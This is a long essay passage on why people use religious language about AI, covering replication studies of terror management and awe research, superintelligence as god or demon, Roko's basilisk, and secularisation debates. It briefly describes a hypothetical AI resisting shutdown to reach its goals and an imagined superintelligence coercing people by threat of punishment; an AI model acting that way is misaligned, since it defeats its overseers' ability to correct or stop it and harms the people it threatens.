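The theory's supporters can still point to the large number of positive results. Hart (2019), in a handbook chapter, calls three decades of data "impressive". Treger and colleagues report that a 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments found an average correlation of 0.35 between death reminders and the expected reactions, a respectable size in social psychology. But an average of published studies can be too high if studies that find no effect go unpublished. In *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues pooled 64 results and found signs that researchers had published selectively or adjusted their analyses until they found an effect.

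In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the method, and applied several corrections for publication bias, which often disagreed. They concluded that some of the studies had found real effects, but that most of the studies were too small and many individual results may be spurious. They advised researchers planning replications to expect a correlation of 0.18, about half the 2010 figure, and to follow expert guidance strictly.

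Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, a hostile review of the same data, is much more pessimistic. It uses the spread of published results to estimate that 11% of experiments would have reached statistical significance if researchers had reported all of them. Suppose researchers ran 1,000 experiments and 110 were significant. An experiment on an effect that does not exist still has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. In the worst case that fits these figures, 937 experiments tested effects that do not exist and produced 47 false positives, while the other 63 tested real effects and all succeeded. Then 47 of the 110 positive results, or 43%, would be false. The 11% estimate is uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 21%. In the worst case, a fifth of the positive results would be false at 21%, and all of them would be false at 5%.

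These figures do not prove that the theory is wrong. Chen and colleagues see more promise in studies published since psychologists began reforming their methods in 2011, but these are too few to settle anything, according to Replication Index. The critic makes the stronger practical point that knowing some of the roughly 800 results are real is not much use if nobody can tell which ones.

Compensatory control has done no better in its most direct test. Kay's 2008 experiment tested whether recalling a loss of control makes people believe more in a controlling God, with about nine people in each group. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated that a study of that size had only a 12% to 17% chance of detecting an effect as large as later research suggested. They repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, with Kay as a co-author, and found moderate to strong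 evidence that there was no effect in either country.

The Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more strongly in a controlling God, but the Dutch showed no such pattern. This correlation does not establish which came first, but it is consistent with a slower version of the theory, in which belief grows over years of feeling powerless rather than after a few minutes of remembering it. That version would apply mainly where religious belief is already common. Researchers have also studied more broadly how people look for order after losing control, for example in conspiracy theories or horoscopes. A review of 55 such studies found a modest average effect, which was smaller but still present when other researchers corrected for unpublished results.

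Supporters of both theories can make a similar argument about the death experiments. Writing for ten minutes for course credit is very different from believing that a technology will kill everyone you know. Rife and colleagues themselves suggest that the usual writing tasks may not prompt enough thoughts of death to make people defend their worldview. This is a reasonable reply to the failed replications, and people who work on AI risk every day may react differently from students. But if the task is too weak to produce the effect, the earlier successes need some other explanation, and the experiments cannot count in the theory's favour.

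### The missing step from belief to words

Even if all these experiments had replicated, they would not show that fear leads people to describe a danger in religious words. Researchers measured the size of a bond, ratings of an essay's author, or agreement with statements about God and science, but did not record which words people chose to describe a danger. The explanation also assumes that religious words relieve a frightened person even if that person doesn't believe what they say, and nobody in this literature has tested that assumption.

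The replication by Rife and colleagues comes closest to testing this explanation, because it counted the death-related words, such as "grave" and "skull", that people formed by completing word fragments. People who spend their days discussing extinction probably do think of such words more readily than most of us. But no fragment could be completed as "god" or "prophet", so the test couldn't show whether religious words also come to mind more readily.

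Very few of the experiments covered extinction either. In the first study by Treger and colleagues, 47 of the 203 participants wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end. The others wrote about their own death, losing all their friends and family, or dental pain. The extinction group's defense of American values did not differ reliably from that of the people who wrote about dental pain or lost relationships, though it should have been the strongest if extinction is the greatest threat to symbolic immortality. The researchers merged these three groups for their main comparison.

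One result did fit the extinction argument. In an analysis that adjusted for age, people who wrote about the end of the world judged the author of an anti-American essay more harshly than did people who wrote about their own death. But the analysis as a whole was not significant, and the study included so many comparisons that one or two would probably have come out this way by chance.

A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could remind half the participants of death or of their own powerlessness, ask everyone to describe a technology that might end humanity, and compare how many religious words each group used. This would measure religious language directly, though researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as religious, which proved difficult with environmental organisations.

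Until someone does this, the witnesses of 1945 are a rough substitute. Conant thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire. If terror alone produced religious language, his notes from the next day should be full of it, but the closest they come is a sky "like the end of the world". The religious account came from Farrell, a practising Catholic. He claimed that most of those present prayed while they waited, when they could do nothing more, which is the kind of behaviour compensatory control theory describes. Two men's accounts cannot settle the matter, and Conant may have left things out. Still, much like the students who set bond for a prostitute, each man fell back on what he already believed. Fear may well explain why a believer prays at such a moment, but it is a much weaker explanation of why an atheist would call a computer program a god.

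## Second explanation: no other words fit something so vast and powerful

A person can call an AI a god without fearing it, if "god" is the most accurate word they can find. An atomic explosion, or a machine far more intelligent than any human, is larger and more powerful than anything people usually describe. Believers have been describing vast and powerful things for thousands of years, and an atheist can use their vocabulary without sharing their beliefs. The case for this explanation rests partly on the scale of these technologies and the awe it causes, and partly on the resemblance between a superintelligence and a god.

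### Things too large to picture

Philosophers described this kind of awe long before the atomic bomb. In 1757 Edmund Burke used "the sublime" for anything great or dangerous enough to terrify people, such as a storm at sea, and observed that they enjoy the terror if the danger is not too close. Burke considered power one of the main sources of the sublime, and his greatest example of power was God. Immanuel Kant's 1790 account depends less on fear. Someone facing an enormous object tries to picture it as a whole and fails, which is unpleasant. But they can still think about it, and even about infinity, which no picture could show, and they find it satisfying to discover that their reason goes further than their imagination.

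Neither account requires any religious belief. The German theologian Rudolf Otto made a stronger claim in *The Idea of the Holy* (1917). He used the word "numinous" for the experience of something overwhelming that both terrifies and attracts, and argued that nobody can define it in ordinary concepts. In his view, believers who speak of God's "wrath" are using the word as a hint to bring the experience to mind in someone who has had it, not to describe a mood. If Otto was right, religious words can evoke an experience that technical terms cannot, and a speaker could use them this way without meaning them literally. Otto would probably have objected to atheists using them, though. He thought the sublime only resembles the numinous, and he asked readers who could not recall a religious experience to stop reading.

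Günther Anders, a German philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, applied a similar idea to technology. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he argued that people can now make far more than they can imagine. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people, but nobody can picture or mourn a hundred thousand deaths. Anders called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods. Technical language does little to close it. Groves could report that the Trinity explosion was equal to at least 15,000 tons of TNT, but few readers could picture that or would have felt much difference had it been 150,000. From Farrell's word "doomsday", they could understand how to feel about the number.

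The psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt turned ideas like these into something researchers could test. In their 2003 account, which Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, awe requires perceiving something vast and needing to change how one understands the world to take it in. The fireball at Trinity easily met both conditions. Superintelligence is a less obvious case, because nobody has seen one, but people also report awe at grand theories.

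### What a superintelligence has in common with a god

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *The Divine Attributes of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the religion website Patheos, quotes the passage and concludes that Good was describing "a god (or a demon)".

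The comparison depends on superior knowledge, great power and uncertain goodwill. Good's definition covers the first, and the proviso about docility implies the other two. Uncertain goodwill matters most. *ASI as the New God* (2024) calls a device "technologically omnipotent" if people see its power as unlimited within a fixed set of actions. By that definition, a pocket calculator is omnipotent at arithmetic. Yet nobody calls a calculator a god, presumably because it doesn't want anything. Interfluidity's *Alignment is the problem of God's love* (2023) says AIs would be "indistinguishable from gods" if they were powerful beyond imagination and also had wills of their own.

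Some Christians reject the comparison to God. *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine* (2025) argues that even a superintelligence would fall far short of God's omniscience. That is true of any machine bound by the laws of physics, but it only rules out comparison to an omniscient god. The Patheos post compares superintelligence to the gods of Athens and Rome, who were powerful and bad-tempered, and whom people tried to appease with sacrifices. "Demon" may be even more accurate. In the stories, a sorcerer summons a demon to get something from it and wrongly assumes that banishing it will be just as easy. Researchers who worry about AI control expect similar trouble shutting down an AI, since a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being turned off before achieving it.

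If the resemblance is real, people who think carefully about superintelligence should run into the same problems as theologians, and they do. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, describes one such problem from the late Middle Ages. Some scholars had pictured a rational universe in which everything has a reason to be as it is. Others, first in Islamic theology and later among Franciscans such as William of Ockham, objected that this limited God's freedom to do otherwise. They instead imagined an agent that could manipulate matter and minds without restriction, and found the result frightening. To deal with this, they distinguished God's "ordered" power (how God has chosen to act) from "absolute" power (everything God could do).

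Moynihan, a historian of ideas, compares this to the distinction between aligned and unaligned AI. An aligned system pursues the goals people want it to. The standard example of an unaligned one is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which would use up the planet, including its people, as raw material. The comparison is apt but limited, because believers trusted God to keep to the ordered way of acting, whereas engineers have to build the restraint themselves. Moynihan also thinks that some of the likeness was inherited from Christianity, which is a different explanation from this one.

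A more general puzzle is whether a being could be all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good at once. Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, argues by analogy that the corresponding properties of an ideal AI might also conflict, in which case nobody could fully solve alignment. In *A Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem*, a later presentation of the argument, Barta gives two reasons for borrowing from theology: theologians have been thinking about omniscience for centuries, and world religions reach more people than the small groups that usually discuss AI safety. The first reason fits this explanation, but the second would apply even if the resemblance between a god and an AI were superficial.

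### Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to live as a Christian even if God probably doesn't exist. Suppose the probability of God's existence is *p*, heaven is infinitely valuable, and living as a Christian means giving up something of finite value *c*. The expected value of living as a Christian is then *p* × ∞ − *c*, which is infinite for any *p* above zero, whereas the expected value of not living as a Christian is finite.

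The best-known objection is that there are many possible gods. One of them might punish Christians and reward everybody else, so both choices offer some chance of an infinite reward. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) reworks the problem with surreal numbers, a number system in which infinite quantities can differ in size, so that a half chance of heaven is worth less than a certainty. This removes some of the technical difficulties with infinity, but the right bet then depends on how likely each god is, a question Pascal had hoped to avoid.

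The same reasoning can work with finite stakes. In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger threatens an astronomically large harm unless the victim hands over something small. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes the victim a paperclip-maximising AI. Somebody who claims to control the universe threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI gives up a few resources. Even if the AI thinks there is only a one in a trillion chance that the threat is real, it should comply whenever the threatened loss is more than a trillion times as large as what it would give up. The AI's problem is close to Pascal's, although nobody in the example is religious.

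Roko's basilisk is the most notorious puzzle of this kind. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of superintelligence took place. LessWrong's page *Roko's Basilisk* explains it in detail. Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that wants to have existed as early as possible, because it could then have prevented more suffering. It cannot change the past, but it might commit itself to punishing people who knew about the danger from technology and did not give everything they had to reducing it. If people in the past could predict this, they would have a reason to give. People who had never thought of such an AI could not respond to the threat, so it would have no reason to punish them. Merely hearing the argument would therefore put a person at risk, which is why it is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

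The argument fails for several reasons. Once the AI exists, torturing people for what they did earlier uses resources and gains it nothing. Some theories of rational choice do allow two agents to cooperate across time if each can predict the other's reasoning in detail, for example by reading the other's source code, but no human knows a future AI nearly that well. Even if someone did, the AI would do best if people believed in the punishment and it never had to carry it out. People can also refuse to give in to blackmail as a matter of policy. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent called Fiona, whose blackmailer foresees that she will not pay and so never sends the threat. The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager also applies, since a different AI might punish people for having helped its rival.

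Commenters on LessWrong mostly rejected the argument at once. A dissenting post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, accepts the consensus against the argument but calls the reasons for that consensus inconclusive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, also thought Roko was wrong, but he deleted Roko's post and banned the subject for years because somebody might find a version that worked. Outsiders took the ban as proof that the forum's users believed in the basilisk. According to Roko, the idea had given at least one person nightmares.

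Roko's basilisk resembles Pascal's wager because both involve a terrible punishment for failing to serve a being whose existence nobody can check. RationalWiki, a website that covered the affair, described the basilisk as a futurist version of the wager and said people used it to win converts and donations. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko argued for the opposite conclusion, that nobody should build such an AI. When another user remarked that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. *A few misconceptions* attributes the misunderstanding partly to "the temptation to round off weird ideas to the nearest religious trope".

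The basilisk therefore supports this explanation but also shows its limits. Roko arrived at something like hellfire through decision theory, which suggests that some religious ideas recur whenever people reason about a sufficiently powerful being. But readers who summarized his argument with the religious comparison got his conclusion backwards.

### Does awe make people believe in the supernatural?

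The argument about scale would be stronger if awe itself pushed people towards religious ideas. *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection* (2014), by Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham, reported five experiments that seemed to show this. Believers often say they felt awe because they were in the presence of God. Valdesolo and Graham tested the reverse, that "awe elicits the perception of the presence of the supernatural", as Valdesolo put it in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experiencing Awe Increases Belief in the Supernatural*.

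In the first experiment, 120 people watched one of three videos: sweeping landscapes from the BBC's *Planet Earth*, comic footage of animals, or an old television interview. They then answered three questions from Aaron Kay's research on compensatory control, rating how strongly they believed that supernatural forces control events. Those who had watched the landscapes believed it more strongly. In other experiments in the series, awe made people more likely to see a human intention behind random strings of numbers. Valdesolo and Graham concluded that awe made people less able to tolerate uncertainty, so they looked for somebody controlling events. If they are right, awe works much as a loss of control does in the first explanation.

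Graziosi and colleagues could not reproduce these results. Their first three studies used new combinations of materials, including a virtual-reality flight in which students rose from the roof of their building until they could see the whole Earth. The fourth was an exact repeat of the 2014 experiment, with the same videos and 300 people. In all four studies, the awe group did feel more awe than the neutral group. The table gives each group's average score for supernatural belief or, in the fourth study, for belief in supernatural control.

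| Study | People | Awe | Other comparison | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature video | 625 | 4.75 | 4.69 (funny animals) | 4.60 |
| Writing about a memory | 570 | 5.30 | 5.32 (happy memory) | 5.50 |
| Virtual reality | 91 | 5.05 | 4.70 (flying down to the building) | 4.98 |
| Exact repeat of 2014 | 300 | 4.75 | 4.39 (funny animals) | 3.99 |

Only the exact repeat gives the original claim any support. Its awe group believed in supernatural control more than its neutral group did (p = .028), by about a third of a standard deviation. But the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant (p = .089), and neither was the difference between the awe and amusement groups (p = .292). Awe probably doesn't explain the higher score. The neutral group, which watched an interview, reported more awe than the amusement group, which watched funny animals (4.27 against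 3.00), yet it had the lowest belief in supernatural control. If awe caused the belief, the amusement group should have had the lowest. Footage of nature, which the awe and amusement videos both showed, may have some effect of its own. Belief in God did not differ significantly between the groups.

Two of the researchers, Graziosi and David Yaden, had already worked with Valdesolo to repeat the experiment in person, with about 300 people on a college campus. Graziosi and colleagues call the pattern of results in that earlier study "virtually identical" to their own in one place, and in another report that it showed no difference even between awe and the neutral video. Either way, the earlier study found no overall effect of awe on belief in supernatural control.

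Defenders of the original finding can reply that a few minutes of television produces very little awe. Graziosi and colleagues take this seriously. Across their studies, people who reported stronger awe tended to score higher on several of the outcomes, although this may only mean that people who are already spiritual feel more awe. The videos were also pleasant. Negami, in a thesis at the University of Waterloo, found that threatening natural scenes made people feel more afraid and powerless than pleasant ones did, and an atomic explosion is certainly closer to the threatening kind. No experimenter can ethically produce awe on the scale of Trinity, so this reply is hard to either support or refute.

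Even strong awe need not lead towards religion. *Awe as a Scientific Emotion* (Gottlieb, Keltner and Lombrozo, 2018) notes that scientists often say awe motivates them to answer questions about nature, and to do so in naturalistic terms. *Awe as a meaning making emotion* suggests why people might differ. When an experience challenges someone's core beliefs, one way to recover is to hold more tightly to beliefs they already have. That fits the Trinity witnesses quite well, since Farrell thought of the Almighty and Ernest Lawrence thought of the calculations.

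### Do people see agents that are not there?

According to a related theory, humans detect agents, meaning beings with intentions, too readily. Mistaking the wind for a predator wastes a little energy, but failing to notice a real predator can be fatal. Evolution should therefore have favoured false alarms, and belief in spirits and gods might have grown out of them. Cognitive scientists of religion call the supposed mechanism a hyperactive agency detection device. If it exists, people would be quick to see a mind in any impressive machine.

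*I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026) tested one simple form of agency detection. Seventy-four people watched 160 short animations. In half of these, twelve dots moved like the joints of a person walking. In the other half, the same dots appeared in scrambled positions. Between 24 and 192 extra moving dots made the walker harder to see. If people's agency detection were hyperactive, they should more often report a walker that wasn't there as the picture got less clear. Instead, they became more inclined to answer that there was no walker, and they missed walkers that were there. Their belief in the supernatural did not predict how readily they reported a walker.

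Expectation made a larger difference. The researchers told half of the participants that 75% of the animations contained a walker and the other half that only 25% did. The first group answered "yes" more readily, especially when the noise was heaviest. Szymanek and colleagues caution that people who could hardly see anything may have been guessing from the percentage. Still, the result supports a newer theory that people perceive agents that aren't there when the evidence is unclear and their culture has led them to expect agents. On that theory, somebody who grew up with films about godlike computers might perceive a god in a chatbot, while somebody without those expectations would not.

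Moving dots are very different from AI, however, and applying the theory to AI has a more basic problem. A false alarm occurs only when no agent is present. Engineers now build AI systems that make plans and carry them out, so a user who sees such a system as pursuing a goal is not imagining an agent, as someone who hears a ghost in the wind is. If the user makes a mistake, it comes later, in concluding that the system is divine.

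### Users who treat chatbots as divine

Some people do draw that conclusion, or at least write as if they do. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) call this "GPTheology". They collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, including ones on futurism, philosophy and Christianity. Some users claimed that God or Satan speaks through ChatGPT, and one said they were "ready to serve the AI Goddess, even if it means death". Others consulted ChatGPT as an oracle, hoped to upload their minds to escape death, or warned that joining brains to AI would produce the Antichrist.

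These examples show that such language exists, but the study cannot show how common it is or how many people mean it. Cheres and colleagues found the posts by searching for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI", so they were bound to find religious language. Posts found with other phrases, such as "I ask AI for life advice", need not involve religion. The researchers then had a small language model, Llama 3 8B, extract the "religious or spiritual points" from each post. It produced 7,857 points, nearly four per post, and the study reports no human check of how many were religious. Cheres and colleagues argue that the religious framing "arose organically" because users chose religious words themselves. Some clearly did, but the search had selected for those users.

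Sincerity is also hard to judge. Cheres and colleagues say users spoke "half-jokingly" about asking GPT for enlightenment, and acknowledge that the user who wanted to serve the AI Goddess may have been ironic. Another user is always polite to chatbots so that "when the AI revolution comes, it will spare me". Several of the parallels in the study are the researchers' own, such as treating a prompt as a prayer and prompt engineering as a ritual, and these are broad enough that they might also apply to searching a library catalogue.

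The study does contain a clearer example of sincere religious language. Anthony Levandowski, a Silicon Valley engineer, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Its stated mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". The church was small and did not last long. Levandowski took the argument about power literally, since he thought that a sufficiently capable machine would meet the description of a god.

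### Would other words do as well?

The claim that awe causes supernatural belief has weak support, because the effect mostly disappeared in larger studies. Even if awe has no such effect, religious words could still be the best available description of a vast and powerful technology. The awe experiments do not test this possibility, since the researchers never asked anyone to describe what they had seen and compare the possible words.

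Taken literally, the claim that no other words fit is false. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine contains no religious vocabulary. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates it in almost mathematical form: a machine is superintelligent if and only if its intelligence far surpasses that of every human in every intellectual domain. Secular words can also describe something as large as anything in scripture. In a 2019 interview that Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) quotes, Sam Altman explained that OpenAI had capped its investors' profits because it could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". In relativity, a point's light cone is the region of space and time that a signal from that point could ever reach.

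A more modest claim, that "God" is a useful shorthand, is easier to defend. The word is short and familiar, and it conveys superior knowledge, great power and uncertain goodwill all at once, whereas the formal definition of superintelligence covers only the first. But many people also take a god to be eternal, to deserve worship or to have moral authority, and a superintelligence need not have any of these properties. The likeness also depends on the religion. *ASI as the New God* acknowledges that Buddhists and Jains generally do not focus on an all-powerful god in the way that Christians and Muslims do.

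Some secular comparisons are just as short. The Patheos post, which also uses gods and demons, compares how a superintelligence might treat people to how people treat ants. This conveys the gap in intelligence and the possible indifference, but ants do not create humans or ask them for favours. People are building AI because they want things from it, much as the Greeks sacrificed to their gods for good harvests and safe voyages. "God" and "demon" could well be the best short English words for a being that people deliberately call up, depend on and may be unable to control. That would explain why an atheist uses them for a machine, but not why so many predictions about the machine also include a day of judgement followed by a perfect age.

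## Third explanation: the stories are inherited from religion

Someone who predicts a day of judgement and then a perfect age may be telling a story they already know. Jews, Christians and Muslims have long taught that history began once, has a purpose and will end. People in societies shaped by these religions learn the plot and its vocabulary whether or not they believe it. Long before anyone applied this claim to AI, historians of ideas argued about a version of it, that the modern belief in progress is really Christian.

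### Is progress a religious idea?

The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that modern ideas such as progress are religious ideas in non-religious form, a claim known as the secularisation thesis. *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, his short paper announcing the book, contrasts the belief in progress with the outlook of the ancient Greeks, who thought that states grow and decay in cycles as living things do. When the Roman general Scipio destroyed Carthage, he reflected that Rome would also fall. The historian Polybius admired the remark and concluded that people should be modest in victory, but did not ask what purpose the rise and fall of cities served.

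The Hebrew prophets expected God to bring history to a goal, and Christians inherited that expectation. As late as 1681, the French bishop Bossuet wrote a history of the world that explained events by divine providence. In 1756, Voltaire continued from Charlemagne, where Bossuet had stopped, but replaced providence with human reason. Löwith argued that Voltaire's idea of progress still assumed that history as a whole leads to a future fulfilment. "We are still Jews and Christians," he concluded, even if we don't think of ourselves that way.

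Hans Blumenberg, a younger German philosopher, attacked this argument in a 1962 lecture and then in a book, translated as *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (Blumenberg, 1983). "Secularisation" can also mean the state's seizure of church property, and Blumenberg thought anyone who accuses the modern world of taking religious ideas should have to prove it as if it were a seizure of property. They would need to identify the property, show that the church had owned it and show that somebody else took it.

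Blumenberg argued that the idea of progress fails this test. In the Bible, the end comes from outside history, whereas believers in progress expect a process already under way to continue. By the seventeenth century, when the idea of progress took shape, Christians also regarded the Last Judgement with more dread than hope, which makes it an unlikely source of optimism. He found likelier sources in astronomy and literature. Astronomers knew that their measurements became more accurate as observations accumulated over long periods, and writers had begun to argue that modern literature could equal that of the ancients.

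This accounts for the modest belief that things can improve, but not for the grand theories of Hegel or Marx, in which all of history necessarily leads somewhere. Blumenberg explained those theories as the result of a process he called reoccupation. Christianity had led Europeans to expect an answer to the question of what history as a whole means. After they gave up the Christian answer, they still felt the need for one, so they used the idea of progress to answer the question, though it was unsuited to that purpose.

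Moynihan illustrates this leftover need with Bertrand Russell, an atheist who mourned that the universe would one day run down and everything humans had achieved would be lost. In Moynihan's view, people feel cheated of eternity only if part of them still expects it. Polybius, by contrast, had never expected Rome to last for ever and was calm about the prospect of its fall.

Löwith replied that it could hardly be an accident that the Greeks never produced a philosophy of history. He still has defenders, including Detlaf in *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*. But Löwith and Blumenberg agreed that Europeans ask where history is going because Christianity taught them to, which is the point that matters most for vocabulary. Blumenberg thought the evangelistic tone of the *Communist Manifesto* showed that communism served a purpose religion had once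 served, but not that the two had the same content.

Applied to AI, Löwith's argument implies that a forecast of a world without disease, death or scarcity is Christian hope with a machine in God's place. Blumenberg's argument implies that the forecast starts from something modern and fairly modest, such as a graph of falling computing costs, and begins to sound religious when people expect it to explain the purpose of human history. A reader who agrees with Blumenberg can therefore accept that computing costs are falling and still doubt that history is heading toward such a world.

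### From Eden to the robotics laboratory

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble made the boldest claim of this kind about technology, arguing that Western engineering has literally been a religious project for about a thousand years. His account starts with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena, who thought the practical arts could help people recover the perfection Adam lost, and ends with nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI.

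Noble's argument is strongest where the engineers and scientists were believers. Francis Bacon hoped that science would restore the power over nature that humanity lost at the Fall. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun became an evangelical Christian, and the crew of Apollo 8 read the opening of Genesis aloud while orbiting the moon. Noble's argument is weaker for AI, because most of the field's founders were not religious and he had to rely more on resemblances between their ideas and religious ones.

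Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec in a 2008 article, "Apocalyptic AI", and the 2010 book that followed. Both groups of writers felt trapped in a bad world and looked forward to a perfect one, where they would live in new and better bodies. Geraci described what Moravec and Kurzweil imagined as a "fantastic paradise", in a passage quoted by Just Tech.

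The anthropologist Beth Singler also studied pessimists. In a 2019 article on existential hope and despair, Singler compared the fears of LessWrong forum users with the optimism at a British conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Speakers at the conference looked forward to a colony in space without suffering or death. Singler treated both groups as apocalyptic, although only the transhumanists expected a paradise.

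### A passage from Kurzweil

The opening chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is a good test of the comparison because it contains most of the plot in a few pages. The "singularity" is a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expects it around 2045. The table compares his forecast, including a few details from later in the book, with the New Testament.

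| Step | New Testament | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt present | Sin and death rule the world | Bodies are frail, and much human thought is petty and limited |
| Crisis | War, plague and the Antichrist | None needed, though new technologies bring serious dangers |
| Transformation | Christ returns to judge the living and the dead | Human and machine intelligence merge |
| Perfected bodies | The dead rise in bodies that cannot decay | People redesign their bodies and live as long as they want |
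| New world | A new heaven and a new earth | Intelligence spreads through the universe and "wakes it up" |

The stories resemble religion most closely in their treatment of the body. Kurzweil has said he hopes to recreate his dead father from DNA, documents and other people's memories, which is much closer to resurrection than to ordinary medical progress. He also knows he sounds religious. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that evolution moves towards the qualities that monotheists attribute to God, though it never quite reaches them.

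Kurzweil's story differs from the religious one in the middle of the plot. He discusses engineered viruses and runaway nanotechnology at length, but as risks to manage, and his better world does not require a catastrophe. His story also has no judgment of the living or the dead. The change comes from inside history, because Kurzweil extrapolates from decades of data on the price and speed of computers. Blumenberg described this difference between progress and eschatology.

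Just Tech draws a fuller parallel, using a six-step plot: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Its AI version begins with the optimists' complaint that bodies are imperfect and minds limited. The threat to survival comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about misaligned superintelligence. The rescuers are the researchers who solve alignment, and the utopia comes from the optimists again. The plot therefore combines the views of different people. Kurzweil's account doesn't need the catastrophe, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone doesn't expect a utopia.

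The essay also describes a last judgement in AI, because only people with money and access may get the benefits. This worry about inequality is reasonable, but it is the essayist's criticism of the forecast, not an event the forecasters predict.

### An old quarrel over perfection

People who want to speed AI up and people who fear it both think that intelligence may soon reach a point at which everything recognisably human disappears. Moynihan traces this idea to Christian arguments about perfection. Perfection here means the complete development of whatever a thing is, good or bad, so even a murder can be perfect.

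The Greek word for "perfect" is related to words meaning "end" and "to die". Neoplatonist philosophers taught that a mind becomes perfect only by losing everything that makes it a separate being. Christian theologians then applied this idea to the history of the world, from Genesis to the last day. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, a medieval movement, did not want to wait and thought they could become divine by throwing off moral restraint. Moynihan calls them "the spiritual accelerationists of their day". The fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa had warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection".

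Moynihan's best evidence that the stories were inherited from religion is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who served as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War. Teilhard came to believe that the history of the cosmos leads towards greater intelligence, and that technological civilisation was building a kind of planetary brain. Several years after the war, he wrote that the next stage would require "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Secular thinkers read him, including the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism". Huxley was a friend of Teilhard's and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his best-known book.

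The evidence for the older links is weaker. Moynihan calls the pattern specifically Christian, but the words offered as evidence that perfection and extinction go together include the Buddhist term *nirvana*. They also include an Arabic word, although the list is supposed to be from Indo-European languages and Arabic isn't one. The claim that Gregory feared perfection because it would mean extinction is a guess, which Moynihan marks with "presumably". Gregory is better known for teaching that perfection in virtue has no limit, so people can grow towards it for ever. Most drastic changes have eager supporters and anxious opponents, so the similarity between the medieval quarrel and the present one doesn't show that one came from the other. To show that, historians would need more people like Teilhard, whose readers they can name.

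Moynihan's practical warning does not depend on this history. Some people seem to hope that an aligned superintelligence will answer every question and end all disagreement, much as Christians awaited a thousand years of happiness on earth. Moynihan considers this hope dangerous because people who think the final answer is within reach may hurry to make it permanent. Reasoning beings will keep revising their values for as long as they exist, so Moynihan wants to make the world "survivable rather than solved".

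It is hard to tell how many people need the warning, because Moynihan does not name anyone in the AI debate who expects a final answer, and the one recent example of overreaching is the ending of Moynihan's own 2020 book on human extinction. Some people who worry about existential risk already agree. The philosopher William MacAskill argued on entirely secular grounds in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity should avoid locking in any one set of values, because the values people hold today probably contain serious mistakes.

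### Crisis and renewal without the Bible

A fever also has a crisis followed by a renewal. Centuries before the Book of Revelation was written, Greek doctors used the word *krisis* for the turning point of an illness, after which the patient recovered or died. A plot this simple turns up almost everywhere, so finding it in a book about AI is weak evidence that the author inherited it from Christianity.

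Just Tech's definition of millenarianism is especially broad, and most disaster films would meet it. In a secular story, a technical breakthrough or a change in regulation can count as the "divine or supernatural intervention". The essay's example is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid.

People don't need an Abrahamic religion to imagine the end of the world, either. The Stoics thought that fire periodically consumes the cosmos, which then begins again. In China in 184 CE, the Yellow Turban rebels announced that the old heaven was dead and that a Yellow Heaven would replace it that year. Many Buddhists await Maitreya, a future Buddha who will restore the true teaching after the world has forgotten it.

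Blumenberg proposed dealing with this problem by counting an idea as borrowed only if it has features specific enough to point to one source. For example, when the sociologist Georg Simmel called the outbreak of the First World War an "absolute situation", the phrase sounded solemn, but nothing in it was distinctively Christian.

By this standard, the words "god" and "demon" are weak evidence of inheritance, because many cultures have both. Raising the dead in improved bodies is stronger evidence. So is an end of history that happens only once, since the fires that destroy the world in Stoic thought recur forever. Blumenberg also thought the New Testament was distinctive in placing the end within the lifetime of people then alive, which left them no reason to care about the world's long-term future.

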